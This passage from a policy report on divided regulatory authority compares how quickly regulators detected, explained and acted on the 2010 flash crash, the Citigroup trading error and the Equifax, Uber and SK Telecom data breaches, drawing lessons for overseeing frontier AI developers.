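Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, looked at American companies in general. They built an index from the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, in which agencies publish rules, proposals and notices. A statistical method called latent Dirichlet allocation, which groups words that tend to occur together, sorted the text since 1994 into 100 topics. For each topic and year, they calculated every agency's share s of the words and combined the shares:

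topic fragmentation = 1 − (sum of s² over all agencies)

A topic's fragmentation score is 0 if one agency writes everything about it. If the SEC writes 5% and the Federal Reserve 95%, the score is 1 − (0.05² + 0.95²), or 0.095. An equal split between two agencies gives 0.5. Nuclear materials and aviation safety are among the least fragmented topics, at 0.34 to 0.38, while freedom of information scores about 0.95.

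They then ran each company's annual report through the same sorting and used the results as weights:

firm exposure = sum over topics of (topic's share of the annual report × topic fragmentation)

A company that devotes half its report to a topic scoring 0.1 and half to one scoring 0.9 would have an exposure of 0.5. Banks rank high because they deal with a few highly fragmented topics, whereas medical companies deal with many less fragmented ones.

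The regressions control for the amount of regulation and compare each company with itself over time. The strictest versions also compare it with others in its industry in the same year. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure, only 0.027 on the index, was associated with extra overhead costs of about $1 per $100 of assets the following year. Productivity fell by 3.2% of a standard deviation and return on assets by about 5% of a standard deviation. Sales grew 4.2% more slowly and assets 5.7% more slowly. These effects are modest for any one company, but they recur across the 60,573 company-years in the final version. In a summary of that version, Kalmenovitz and colleagues (2026) add that fragmentation makes small firms more likely to leave an industry, and that they randomly rematched companies with topics 1,000 times to check that the results were not accidental.

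They attribute the cost more to inconsistent demands than to duplicated ones, because fragmentation harms companies less where agencies write documents jointly. In the draft, its effect on overheads was 0.432 for companies that deal mainly with jointly written topics and 0.545 for other companies. That difference of about a fifth is small if inconsistency is the main problem, but it probably understates what full coordination would save, because companies in the first group still face some separately written rules.

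The index measures how many agencies write about a topic, whether or not their authority overlaps. It also covers only costs to companies and leaves out any harm to the public that a second agency prevented.

Around the financial crisis of 2008–09, the volume of text from the SEC rose by 18%, from the Federal Reserve by 130% and from the CFTC by 520%, and the average company's exposure to fragmentation jumped before falling back. Competition for credit would produce this kind of rush after a public disaster, but Congress also gave these agencies new work in 2010. According to the 2026 summary, federal employees' promotions are correlated with their agency's activity, particularly its expansion into topics outside its core expertise. At least in rule-making, then, officials have a career reason to move into areas they share with other agencies, a motive the blame-avoidance model leaves out.

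Newer studies identify further costs. *Spillovers from Regulatory Fragmentation* (2024) links companies' exposure to fragmented regulation with higher effective tax rates. On Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* reports that fragmentation deters takeovers, specifically marginal ones. Another post there, *Fragmented Securities Regulation*, is more relevant to detection. Listed banks without a holding company file their disclosures with a bank regulator instead of the SEC, so investors have to search a separate system. The post argues that this makes share prices less efficient. This is a commercial example of stranded information, since the documents are public but many of the people who could use them look elsewhere.

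### Fifty versions of a reporting duty

American states also passed separate laws requiring companies to tell people when a breach had exposed their personal data. The states acted at different times, so researchers can compare identity theft in states that had a law and states that did not yet. This comparison tests whether a reporting duty reduces harm, regardless of who supervises the company.

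Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, describes an early version of the best-known study, which used data from 2002 to 2007 and found that these laws reduced identity theft by only 2% on average. The effect was not statistically significant, and a trade publication announced that the laws did not work. The blog post *Please read more carefully* objected that the data might be too poor to show an effect. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) added two years of data in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

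Even a perfect law of this kind would not prevent most identity theft, since breaches caused at most 35% of the known cases. The effect of these laws is also hard to measure. The data come from complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, and a letter about a breach may prompt people to report thefts they would otherwise have missed, which would hide part of a law's benefit. A company with customers in many states may also notify all of them once a few states require it, so states without a law benefit too.

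*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still described the effectiveness of data breach notification laws as "far from settled". Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, objects to treating them as one policy. Some require companies to notify a regulator as well as customers, and the laws also differ in who can enforce them and how likely harm must be before the duty applies. Kesari compares each adopting state with a weighted blend of other states, using identity-theft reports since 2000, to distinguish when the laws work from when they do not. For AI incidents, that distinction is more useful than an average effect, because a legislature has to choose who receives reports and what threshold triggers them, and an average over fifty different choices gives little guidance on either.

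### Slow data and fast events

The bank and adviser studies are strong evidence that a firm's treatment depends on which supervisor examines it, even under identical rules, and the work on fragmentation shows that having many agencies write the rules imposes costs on firms. None of this work measures how quickly regulators respond in an emergency. Bank examinations take place a year or more apart, and the studies of advisers and fragmentation use yearly figures, which cannot distinguish a three-day delay from a three-week one. A CAMELS grade also records what an examiner concluded, but not when anyone first suspected trouble.

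Incentives also differ in an emergency. State bank examiners were lenient when strictness threatened local jobs and the harm from waiting was uncertain. An obvious disaster may end that leniency, but a regulator that sees an ambiguous early sign at an AI developer with many local employees is in a position closer to the bank examiners'. In that case, the authority with the closest ties to the company might well be the slowest to act.

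Agarwal and colleagues recommended tripwires for European banking that let a more distant regulator step in, especially in bad times and at large institutions. The remedy also fits frontier AI, but it needs a measurement that both regulators accept. Banks have capital ratios, while AI developers have no equally settled measure of how close they are to serious trouble.

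## Case record: automated trading

Exchanges timestamp orders to a fraction of a second, so records of a market crash can reveal delays that don't appear in yearly figures. The best-documented case is the "flash crash" on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points and briefly lost $1 trillion in value. Most of the drop reversed within about 20 minutes. The SEC oversaw the shares and the CFTC oversaw the futures contracts based on them, but automated traders bought and sold both at once.

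### The flash crash

The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades on an exchange owned by CME Group in Chicago. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the final joint report by the two agencies' staffs, describes how the firm's selling program made the fall worse. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price, so it sold faster as trading increased. It finished in about 20 minutes, although the same firm had once taken more than five hours to sell as many.

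Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and then passed them back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds just after 2:45, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program's formula counted all of this trading as demand. Meanwhile, traders who profit from price differences bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the share market.

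At 2:45:28 CME's computers automatically halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) attributes the halt to a check for cascades of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a chosen level. If the latest trade would set off enough of these orders to push the E-mini outside a preset range of six points in either direction, the system pauses trading to give buyers time to appear.

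When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, although the firm's program kept selling for several more minutes. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with bringing buyers back. The continued selling makes this explanation plausible, because it suggests that the problem was a shortage of buyers. With only one episode, however, we cannot tell whether the price would have recovered without the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a joint advisory committee to the two agencies also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short if important news broke.

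CME Group was less willing to blame the large sale. In a response quoted by the finance blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. But most of that volume came when buyers were far more plentiful.

The pause in futures did not stop the fall in shares. Procter & Gamble reached its low, 36% below its 2:40 price, at 2:47:15, more than a minute and a half after the E-mini reopened. Many automated traders had withdrawn from the share market, leaving only "stub quotes", which are placeholder offers at prices so extreme that nobody expects to trade at them. Some shares sold for a penny. About 14% of American securities fell by more than 10%, and exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of assets and trade like shares, were especially badly affected.

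That evening the exchanges and FINRA cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. This reversed the most extreme losses, but an investor who had sold at a 55% discount still bore the loss. The CFTC and SEC staffs concluded that the rules for cancelling trades needed to be more consistent and predictable.

Share exchanges had automatic safeguards too, but these did not work together. When a share's price moved too quickly, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in it, while other exchanges carried on as usual. Some traders believed this only sent sell orders to places with fewer buyers, while others thought the slowdown had drawn buyers in. Two exchanges also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, the New York Stock Exchange's sister exchange, which the rules allowed if it repeatedly took more than a second to respond. A coordinated halt covering both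 shares and futures existed, but at that time of day it required a 20% fall in the Dow, so it never took effect.

### Why the explanation took nearly five months

The SEC and CFTC published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*) and their final report on September 30, 147 days after it. Rivalry explains little of that delay. The agencies had already published a joint plan for harmonising their rules in October 2009, and the advisory committee that the plan proposed made the crash its first item of business.

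The main obstacle was incomplete data. The CFTC could get the complete E-mini order book from one exchange and could order traders to hand over their records, as it did with more than 40 large traders. But it had no comparable data on shares, and the SEC had none on futures. The SEC also lacked a complete record of trading in shares, the market it oversaw.

The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) reports that each exchange kept records in its own format, and that these records identified the broker behind an order but not the customer. To learn the customer's name, SEC investigators had to ask brokers for another set of records, which gave the date of each trade but not the time. The same customer could appear under different names at different brokers, and investigators could wait days or weeks for complete answers.

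By early July the CFTC had completed a detailed analysis of the E-mini order book. The SEC needed nearly five months to reconstruct the order books for shares. Its staff merged more than 5.3 billion records from the four exchanges that could supply data, but these covered only about 90% of the day's activity. Mary Schapiro, then SEC chair, said the work had taken dozens of specialists four months, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves National Market System to Better Track Trades* (2012).

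The two agencies were investigating the same event under similar public pressure, so the difference between them helps explain the delay. Most of it came from records scattered within the SEC's own jurisdiction, and merging the SEC with the CFTC in 2009 would not have put those records in one place. The narrower effect of divided authority was that nobody could tell the futures market had lost its buyers first until both analyses were ready.

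The agencies acted before they had that answer. On May 20, the SEC told Congress that within two weeks of the crash, the exchanges and FINRA had proposed a five-minute trading pause for any S&P 500 stock whose price moved more than 10% in five minutes. The SEC approved the pauses on June 10, five weeks after the crash.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC's longer-term remedy was the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of every order for American shares and options from creation to execution or cancellation. The agency proposed it on May 26, 2010, 20 days after the crash, but an SEC official told Markets Media that staff had largely prepared the proposal beforehand. The crash provided a vivid example of the problem and increased support for the idea.

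Even so, the commissioners adopted the rule only in July 2012, by a 3-2 vote, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Adopts Rule for Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012). It required the exchanges and FINRA to submit a joint plan within 270 days. They filed one in September 2014, and the SEC approved a plan in November 2016. The first contractor missed its deadlines and lost the job in 2019. Brokers began reporting to the system in June 2020, ten years after the crash.

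Disputes followed over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail. Its builders had spent more than $500 million on it, it was still incomplete, and running it cost nearly $200 million a year, according to Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model*. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan that let exchanges pass their share of the costs to brokers. The American Securities Association, a trade group, and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the plan in court. On July 25, 2025, a federal appeals court struck it down as arbitrary but left the audit trail in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025).

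The SEC replaced it with a two-year arrangement that splits the cost of each trade evenly between the exchange or association involved, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The same two opponents were back in court by May 2026, as the Berry and Coleman (2026) brief supporting them shows. In March 2026, the SEC also approved changes that relaxed the system's processing deadlines and let its operators delete data more than three years old. These changes were expected to save $50 million to $70 million a year, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026).

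In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the agency would take control from 29 exchanges and associations, and that money from Congress would replace industry fees. The proposal would rescind the 2012 rule, according to Newsroom America, but firms would still report much the same data. SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade group, supports the change, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The public can comment until January 25, 2027, so in early December 2026 the exchanges and associations still run the system.

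The SEC believed in 2012 that such a record would have made its analysis of the flash crash much faster. That seems right for shares, but the audit trail does not cover futures. If a crash began in the E-mini today, investigators would still have to combine the SEC's records with the CFTC's to find out which market fell first. The long delay also shows that a shared system can be slow to build when its many owners have to agree on how to build it and who pays.

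### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors and the CFTC accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders he intended to cancel. The CFTC said his program kept large sell orders in the E-mini market for more than two hours on the day of the crash, and that at times they made up 20% to 29% of all visible offers to sell. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

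CME noticed Sarao long before his arrest. According to the CFTC's complaint, the exchange sent him a message on the day of the crash reminding him that orders must be genuine. But the decisive lead came from another trader who, according to the journalist Liam Vaughan's *Flash Crash* (2020), replayed the order data from May 6, spotted the pattern and took it to the CFTC's whistleblower programme. Congress created that programme two months after the crash.

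The CFTC had obtained the E-mini order book in 2010, so it did not miss Sarao for lack of data. The whistleblower knew what to look for in the same records. This qualifies the earlier prediction that detection depends mainly on separate sources of information, since a second reader with different expertise can sometimes find what the first missed.

How much Sarao contributed to the crash is disputed. The CFTC argued that his orders helped create the imbalance between buyers and sellers, not that they caused the crash alone. By its own chronology, he withdrew them at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin analysed detailed order data and concluded that his spoofing was very unlikely to have caused the crash. They blamed market conditions that day and the way the investment firm carried out its large sale.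 Their conclusion is largely consistent with the main account in the official 2010 report, but that report did not mention Sarao's orders. The agencies therefore published their account in 147 days, before they had uncovered everything relevant.

### Five agencies and the Treasury market

The market for US government bonds also swung suddenly on October 15, 2014. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. Yields fall when prices rise, so buying had outpaced selling. No news during those 12 minutes explained the swing. Over the whole day, the yield moved within a range of 0.37 points but ended only 0.06 points below where it started.

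Responsibility for this market was even more divided. The Treasury Department issues the bonds and writes some of the rules for dealers. The Federal Reserve supervises many of the banks that trade them, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York trades in the market for the central bank. The SEC oversees brokers and the CFTC oversees bond futures. The five published a joint staff report on July 13, 2015, 271 days after the event. By then the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a standing forum for financial regulators, had existed for five years.

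The staffs found no single cause. They described a rush of trading and a sharp fall in the number of standing orders, in a market where high-speed firms had come to account for much of the activity. They could study bond futures and the electronic platforms on which dealers and high-speed firms traded, but no agency routinely collected comparable data on dealers' trades with their customers. In October 2016, the SEC approved a rule requiring many dealers to report their trades, and reporting began in July 2017.

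The five agencies were slower than the two, which fits the theory that coordination becomes slower as more bodies have to agree. But the comparison cannot separate that effect from two others. The 2014 swing did far less damage, which may have reduced the urgency, and missing data would have slowed a single agency too.

### Citigroup's mistaken sale

In the third case, the agencies could see almost at once what had gone wrong. On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered 58 million in the field for the number of units, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares. The bank's automatic limits blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a program designed to sell gradually over the day, and the trader cancelled the order after $1.4 billion had sold. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes.

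Two British regulators announced fines against Citigroup's London trading company on May 22, 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of large financial firms, fined it £33.9 million. Germany's regulator, BaFin, fined a German subsidiary of the bank about €13 million the following month.

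The regulators had different duties, but their subject matter overlapped heavily. The FCA looked at whether the company had proper controls on algorithmic trading and had protected the market from disorder. It criticised the company for having no firm block on the whole order and for letting the trader dismiss a warning screen without reading every message. The PRA examined whether weak controls made the company itself unsafe, and covered failings going back to 2018. BaFin enforced German requirements for trading systems against a separate legal entity.

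This was partly duplicated inquiry under the definition used here, because both British regulators had to establish how the same trade passed through the same controls. Their simultaneous announcements suggest that they coordinated. The penalty notices do not show how often Citigroup had to supply the same evidence twice, so the extra burden is unknown. That burden cannot have interfered with containment, because the trader had cancelled the order long before any investigation began.

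### Seconds to halt, months to explain

The table measures each event from the sudden market movement and counts only steps by public agencies as official action.

| | Flash crash, 2010 | Treasury market, 2014 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Minutes at most | Minutes at most | Minutes |
| Reporting delay | Very short, as prices were public | Very short, as prices were public | Same day at most |
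| Action delay | 5 weeks, until pauses for individual shares | About 2 years, until the reporting rule | About 2 years, until the British fines |
| Explanation delay | 147 days | 271 days | 751 days |

Some action delays are more serious than others. The Treasury market recovered without official help, and Citigroup's trader had already stopped the mistaken sale, so neither event required an emergency order. Exchanges and FINRA cancelled trades on the evening of the flash crash, so counting their decisions reduces its action delay to a few hours. Citigroup acknowledged the trader's error on the day it happened. The 751 days are how long British regulators took to publish a full account of why its controls had failed.

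Automatic safeguards still acted much sooner than officials did. CME's pause came 13 minutes after the large sale began and about five minutes after prices started to plunge, and Citigroup's limits blocked more than half of the mistaken order before it reached the market. Both safeguards could work without identifying a cause because each relied on a number that a computer could check immediately and already had authority to act on. Exchanges can also undo some of the damage afterwards, which is impossible once a thief has copied personal data.

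Automatic halts can still be badly designed. After the flash crash, the SEC introduced trading pauses for individual securities. On August 24, 2015, a revised version of these pauses halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. With so many prices missing, traders struggled to value some funds. SEC staff later studied the halts, and the exchanges changed their rules for reopening trading.

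An explanation that takes too long to help during a crash can still help regulators prepare for the next one. After the flash crash, regulators revised the market-wide trading halt so that a 7% fall in the S&P 500 would trigger it. The revised halt stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, and neither the SEC nor the CFTC had to decide each time whether prices had fallen far enough.

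### The SEC and CFTC's 2026 agreement

The SEC and CFTC tried again to improve their joint work on March 11, 2026, when they signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) to replace one from 2018. They agreed to share data about specific incidents on request and to tell each other about events that could harm a market in which they both have an interest. Senior staff will act as central points of contact. When an enforcement investigation may fall under both agencies' authority, they will try to consult from the start, which could reduce duplicate investigations and conflicting penalties.

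The law firm Foley & Lardner (2026) points out that none of this is binding. Each agency decides whether to share information, and either can leave the agreement with 30 days' notice. The agreement sets no deadline for answering a request in an emergency and does not name a lead agency for an event that affects both markets.

The agencies were already willing to work together in 2010, so a stronger promise to cooperate would probably have saved little time. Compatible records would have saved much more. On compatibility, the agreement commits the agencies only to "work toward practical interoperability where feasible", meaning data standards and analytical tools that work together.

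The exchanges, which operate the automatic halts, are not parties to the agreement. An agency that receives confidential information under the agreement generally needs the other agency's consent before passing it to an exchange. The agencies have promised not to withhold consent unreasonably, but in a crash that unfolds in minutes, getting consent could take too long.

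## Case record: data breaches

A data breach is harder to see than a collapse in market prices, because a thief who copies a database leaves the original in place. Often only the company that holds the data can notice the theft, and it then decides whom to tell. The best-documented example is the 2017 breach of Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus. These companies collect records of people's debts and payments and sell them to lenders, mostly without dealing with those people. The intruders took data on about 147 million Americans and 13.8 million people in Britain.

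### How the theft went unnoticed

On March 8, 2017, the US government's computer emergency team warned of a flaw in Apache Struts, a common tool for building web applications. According to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), Equifax forwarded the warning using an out-of-date mailing list, so it never reached the people who should have installed the fix. A scan a week later missed the flaw. Intruders had found the flaw on March 10. On May 13, in what Equifax called a separate incident, attackers began taking data. They found unencrypted passwords that gave them access to 48 more databases, and ran about 9,000 queries.

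Equifax had a device to inspect network traffic for signs of an attack, but a digital certificate the device needed had expired, so encrypted traffic passed through unchecked. On July 29 an administrator renewed the certificate and soon saw signs of the intrusion. GAO says the certificate expired about ten months before the breach, but the House oversight committee's report, *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), says the device had been inactive for 19 months. GAO relied on what Equifax told it and did not check the company's security independently.

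### Who could have looked beforehand

Two federal agencies oversaw credit bureaus. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforced the Safeguards Rule, which requires financial companies to assess and control risks to customers' data. It could investigate suspected violations but could not conduct routine examinations, so it typically acted after an incident. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had supervised the larger credit bureaus since 2012 and could send in examiners, but Congress had excluded the Safeguards Rule from its authority, so neither agency could routinely examine the bureaus for compliance with the rule.

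The rule itself was weak. GAO's *Consumer Data Protection* (2019) explains that the FTC could not fine a company for a first violation. The FTC could seek compensation for victims, but it had to identify them and show what they had lost, which is difficult when identity theft may happen years after a breach. FTC staff also doubted that the rule covered everyone in a credit bureau's files, because it protects the customers of financial institutions and many of these people had never bought anything from the bureau.

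This was only partly a jurisdictional gap. In October 2017, a month after Equifax announced the breach, the CFPB began examining credit bureaus' data security under its existing general power to assess risks to consumers and look for unfair or deceptive practices. Unless it found a violation, it could only make recommendations, but even a recommendation might have drawn attention to the problem. A Senate subcommittee's report, *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach* (2019), describes a 2015 internal audit that found more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities still unfixed. An examiner who asked for the company's security audits could have read it two years before the theft.

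Such a request was unlikely because the CFPB chose what to examine mainly on the basis of complaints, public filings and its own past findings. Consumers complained about errors in their credit reports, but could not see whether Equifax had updated its software. Earlier examinations had concentrated on accuracy and disputes, so their findings gave examiners little reason to look at security.

Business customers could also check a credit bureau's security. One of the three national bureaus told GAO that it received 30 to 50 requests a month from financial institutions to review its security. The value of such reviews depends on whether the customers examine the security themselves. Equifax's British subsidiary sent data to its American parent for processing. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2023), the subsidiary had a contractual right to audit the parent but never did, even though it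 knew the parent had serious problems installing software fixes. The subsidiary's security executive relied on certificates showing that the parent met an international standard, without reading the audits behind them. The FCA, one of the two British regulators that fined Citigroup, had regulated the subsidiary since April 2014.

The CFPB now considers data breaches and cyberattacks when choosing which companies to examine, but GAO reports that as of February 2026 Congress had still not given the FTC power to fine companies for first violations of the Safeguards Rule.

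### Forty days before the regulators knew

Equifax told the FBI about the breach on August 2, four days after discovering it. It told the regulators responsible for consumers on September 7, 40 days after the discovery and the same day it told the public. The reporting delay counts as only four days because the FBI is an authority, even though the FBI's task was to find the thieves.

Equifax also failed to share information internally. It knew by August 29 that the intruders might have accessed British data, but told its British subsidiary about the breach only five minutes before the public announcement. The subsidiary's security executive, who was visiting headquarters, said that on September 1 a superior had told him about a large incident and threatened him with dismissal if he asked more questions or told anyone.

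The next morning, the subsidiary's compliance staff sent a draft notice for the FCA to the parent company for approval. While they waited, the FCA read about the breach in the press and telephoned them. The staff could not say how many people the breach affected, because the parent had cut off the subsidiary's access to the data as a security measure. A week later the subsidiary announced that it would probably need to contact fewer than 400,000 people, although it believed the breach might affect more than 15 million. British newspapers reported the smaller number as the total.

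Three of Equifax's largest government customers also had no early warning. The Internal Revenue Service, the Social Security Administration and the Postal Service used the company to check people's identities, but their contracts required it to report only breaches of the systems that served them. Each agency then inspected Equifax's data centre in Georgia separately and found only minor technical problems. Officials told GAO it was unclear whether any single agency was responsible for coordinating the government's response to such a breach at a private company. The Department of Homeland Security offered help, but Equifax declined because it had already hired a consultant.

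### Many inquiries into one breach

| Body | Date of outcome | Result | Joint or separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial regulators of eight states | June 2018 | Order to improve security, no fine | Joint examination |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | September 2018 | £500,000 | Separate, in parallel with the FCA |
| FTC | July 2019 | Security order and consumer fund of $300 million to $425 million, no fine | Joint settlement |
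| CFPB | July 2019 | $100 million | Joint settlement |
| 48 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico | July 2019 | $175 million | Joint investigation and settlement |
| New York Department of Financial Services | July 2019 | $10 million | Own investigation, as well as the eight-state examination |
| Attorneys general of Massachusetts and Indiana | 2020 | $18.2 million and $19.5 million | Separate lawsuits |
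| UK FCA | October 2023 | £11.2 million | Separate, partly repeating the ICO's work |

American authorities avoided some duplication by settling with Equifax together, though they had first investigated separately. FTC (2019) describes a single agreement worth at least $575 million, with one fund for consumers. Nikolova reports in *NY authorities reach settlement with Equifax over 2017 data breach* that New York's financial regulator joined the eight-state examination and also ran its own inquiry, while the state's attorney general investigated separately. In Massachusetts, the banking regulator signed the eight-state order while the attorney general was suing the company.

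The remedies also overlapped. The eight-state order and the FTC settlement both required Equifax to assess its risks, improve how it installed software fixes and involve its board in overseeing security. These requirements were compatible, so Equifax could use much of the same work to satisfy both.

In Britain the ICO enforces data-protection law and the FCA regulates financial firms' conduct. In 2017 the FCA told Parliament that the authority with the most applicable powers would lead on each matter, but Privacy Laws & Business' *Equifax fined maximum amount under DP Act 1998 for security breach* comments that it was not clear which body was the right one. Both regulators investigated the 2017 Equifax breach, and Regulation Tomorrow's *Avoiding, managing and responding to cyber incidents* describes their findings as similar. The FCA also examined misleading public statements and the mishandling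 of complaints, but complaints accounted for only about 15% of its fine. The FCA took six years to finish, and Bird & Bird's *FCA fines Equifax 11 million for 2017 cybersecurity customer data breach* says the reason for the delay is unclear.

All these inquiries came too late to interfere with containment, because Equifax had taken the affected website offline on July 30, before any regulator knew of the theft. They could have interfered with the later work of helping consumers, but there is no record that they did. The British subsidiary ran short of staff, but mainly because of the number of complaints, and it moved people from checking the quality of replies to answering complaints. When its compliance team reviewed 33 complaints that autumn, it found that the handling of 94% of them fell short of the required standard.

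### Uber hid a breach during an investigation

A regulator can fail to notice a company's next breach even while investigating that company, as happened with the ride-hailing company Uber. In 2014 an intruder reached Uber drivers' data with an access key that an engineer had posted on GitHub, a website for sharing code. New York's attorney general fined the company $20,000 in January 2016 for reporting that breach late. The FTC was also investigating Uber's security and had formally demanded information about any other unauthorised access to personal data.

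Between October 13 and November 15, 2016, intruders again used a key from GitHub, this time from a private repository, and copied Uber's data on 57 million riders and drivers. They emailed Uber on November 14 to demand money. Ten days earlier, the company's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the FTC under oath about how it protected data.

Uber paid the intruders $100,000 through a programme meant to reward researchers who report flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Sullivan kept the breach from the company lawyers who were dealing with the FTC. In August 2017 the FTC, unaware of the new breach, announced a proposed settlement over the earlier one. Uber disclosed the new breach only on November 21, after new management had investigated. By then the same intruders had also attacked Lynda.com, an online training company. An earlier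 report might have helped to prevent that attack.

The FTC had asked the right question but relied entirely on Uber for the answer. Another agency writing to Uber's lawyers would probably have received the same incomplete answer, unless it could also get information from the intruders, the engineers or GitHub.

After the disclosure, the FTC revised its settlement but could not fine Uber for a first violation. All 50 states and the District of Columbia settled jointly with Uber for $148 million in September 2018. British, Dutch and French privacy regulators coordinated through a European task force but imposed separate fines of £385,000, €600,000 and €400,000 respectively. A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a crime, and he received three years' probation.

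### The case for many enforcers

Some lawyers defend this kind of overlap as a safeguard against a weak or passive federal agency. Danielle Citron argues in *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (2016) that state attorneys general have developed and enforced privacy standards where federal protection was lacking. The Equifax case supports that claim. The eight states began their examination in November 2017, and their order came more than a year before the federal settlement. State regulators said the order addressed deficiencies that remained after Equifax's own repairs, according to the Associated Press (2018). CBS News reported that no federal agency had announced any enforcement action a year after the breach became public.

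At least one federal agency may have been passive. Reuters reported in February 2018, citing unnamed sources, that the CFPB's new leadership had pulled back from a full investigation of Equifax and had not issued subpoenas or sought sworn testimony from executives. The CFPB eventually joined the settlement and collected the largest civil penalty of any single agency. It might have done so without pressure from the states, but they were already investigating, and a federal agency that did nothing would have stood out.

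Additional enforcers also raised the penalties. The FTC could not fine either company, but the states collected large sums from both. BreachExchange lists Massachusetts and Indiana as the only states outside the joint Equifax settlement. Massachusetts later won about $6 per affected resident, and Indiana won about $5. New York's attorney general received $9.2 million, or about $1 per affected resident, and the fine from the state's financial regulator brings its total to just over $2 per resident. In Britain, the ICO imposed the highest fine allowed by the law in force at the time of the breach, and the FCA's fine was 22 times as large.

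Larger penalties can become excessive. Amanda Rose warns in *The Multienforcer Approach to Securities Fraud Deterrence* (2010) that when several enforcers can punish the same securities fraud, none of them controls the total penalty. A company that expects fines from many authorities also has more to gain by hiding a data breach, so penalties for concealment need to rise along with those for poor security. Sullivan's conviction provides some deterrence, but it came almost six years after the breach.

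The defence is strongest for enforcement after a breach. State regulators also had powers over Equifax before the theft, and Massachusetts had a data-security law with more specific requirements than the federal rule. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2018) called the multistate examination evidence of the states' responsiveness, but the states began it only after Equifax had announced the breach.

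### SK Telecom and the four delays

A breach at SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, produced a faster official response in 2025. The company found malware on the evening of April 18 and reported it to the government's internet security agency on April 20, missing the 24-hour legal deadline. Intruders had taken authentication data for nearly 27 million subscriber identities, which criminals could use to copy SIM cards. The company offered free replacement cards but ran short. On May 1 the science ministry told it to stop signing up new customers until it had enough cards for existing ones. This was formally guidance rather than an order, but the company complied.

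On July 4 the ministry published the findings of a joint team of officials and outside experts. The team found that the first malware dated from August 2021 and that the company had discovered an infected server in February 2022 but had not reported it. South Korea's privacy regulator ran a separate investigation and fined the company about 135 billion won ($97 million) in August.

| | Equifax, 2017 | Uber, 2016 | SK Telecom, 2025 |
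|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 77 days | 32 days | 3 years and 8 months |
| Reporting delay | 4 days to the FBI, 40 to regulators | 372 days | Under 2 days |
| Action delay | 331 days, until the eight-state order | 681 days, until the states' settlement | 13 days until the ministry's guidance, about 4 months until the fine |
| Explanation delay | 474 days, until GAO's first report | 546 days, until the FTC's revised complaint | 3 years and 11 months, but 77 days from detection |

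In all three cases the company found the breach itself or heard of it from the intruders, and no regulator detected it. SK Telecom's detection delay is long partly because it is counted from the first malware, while Equifax's is counted from the theft of data in May. Counting from the first intrusion in March would raise Equifax's delay to 141 days.

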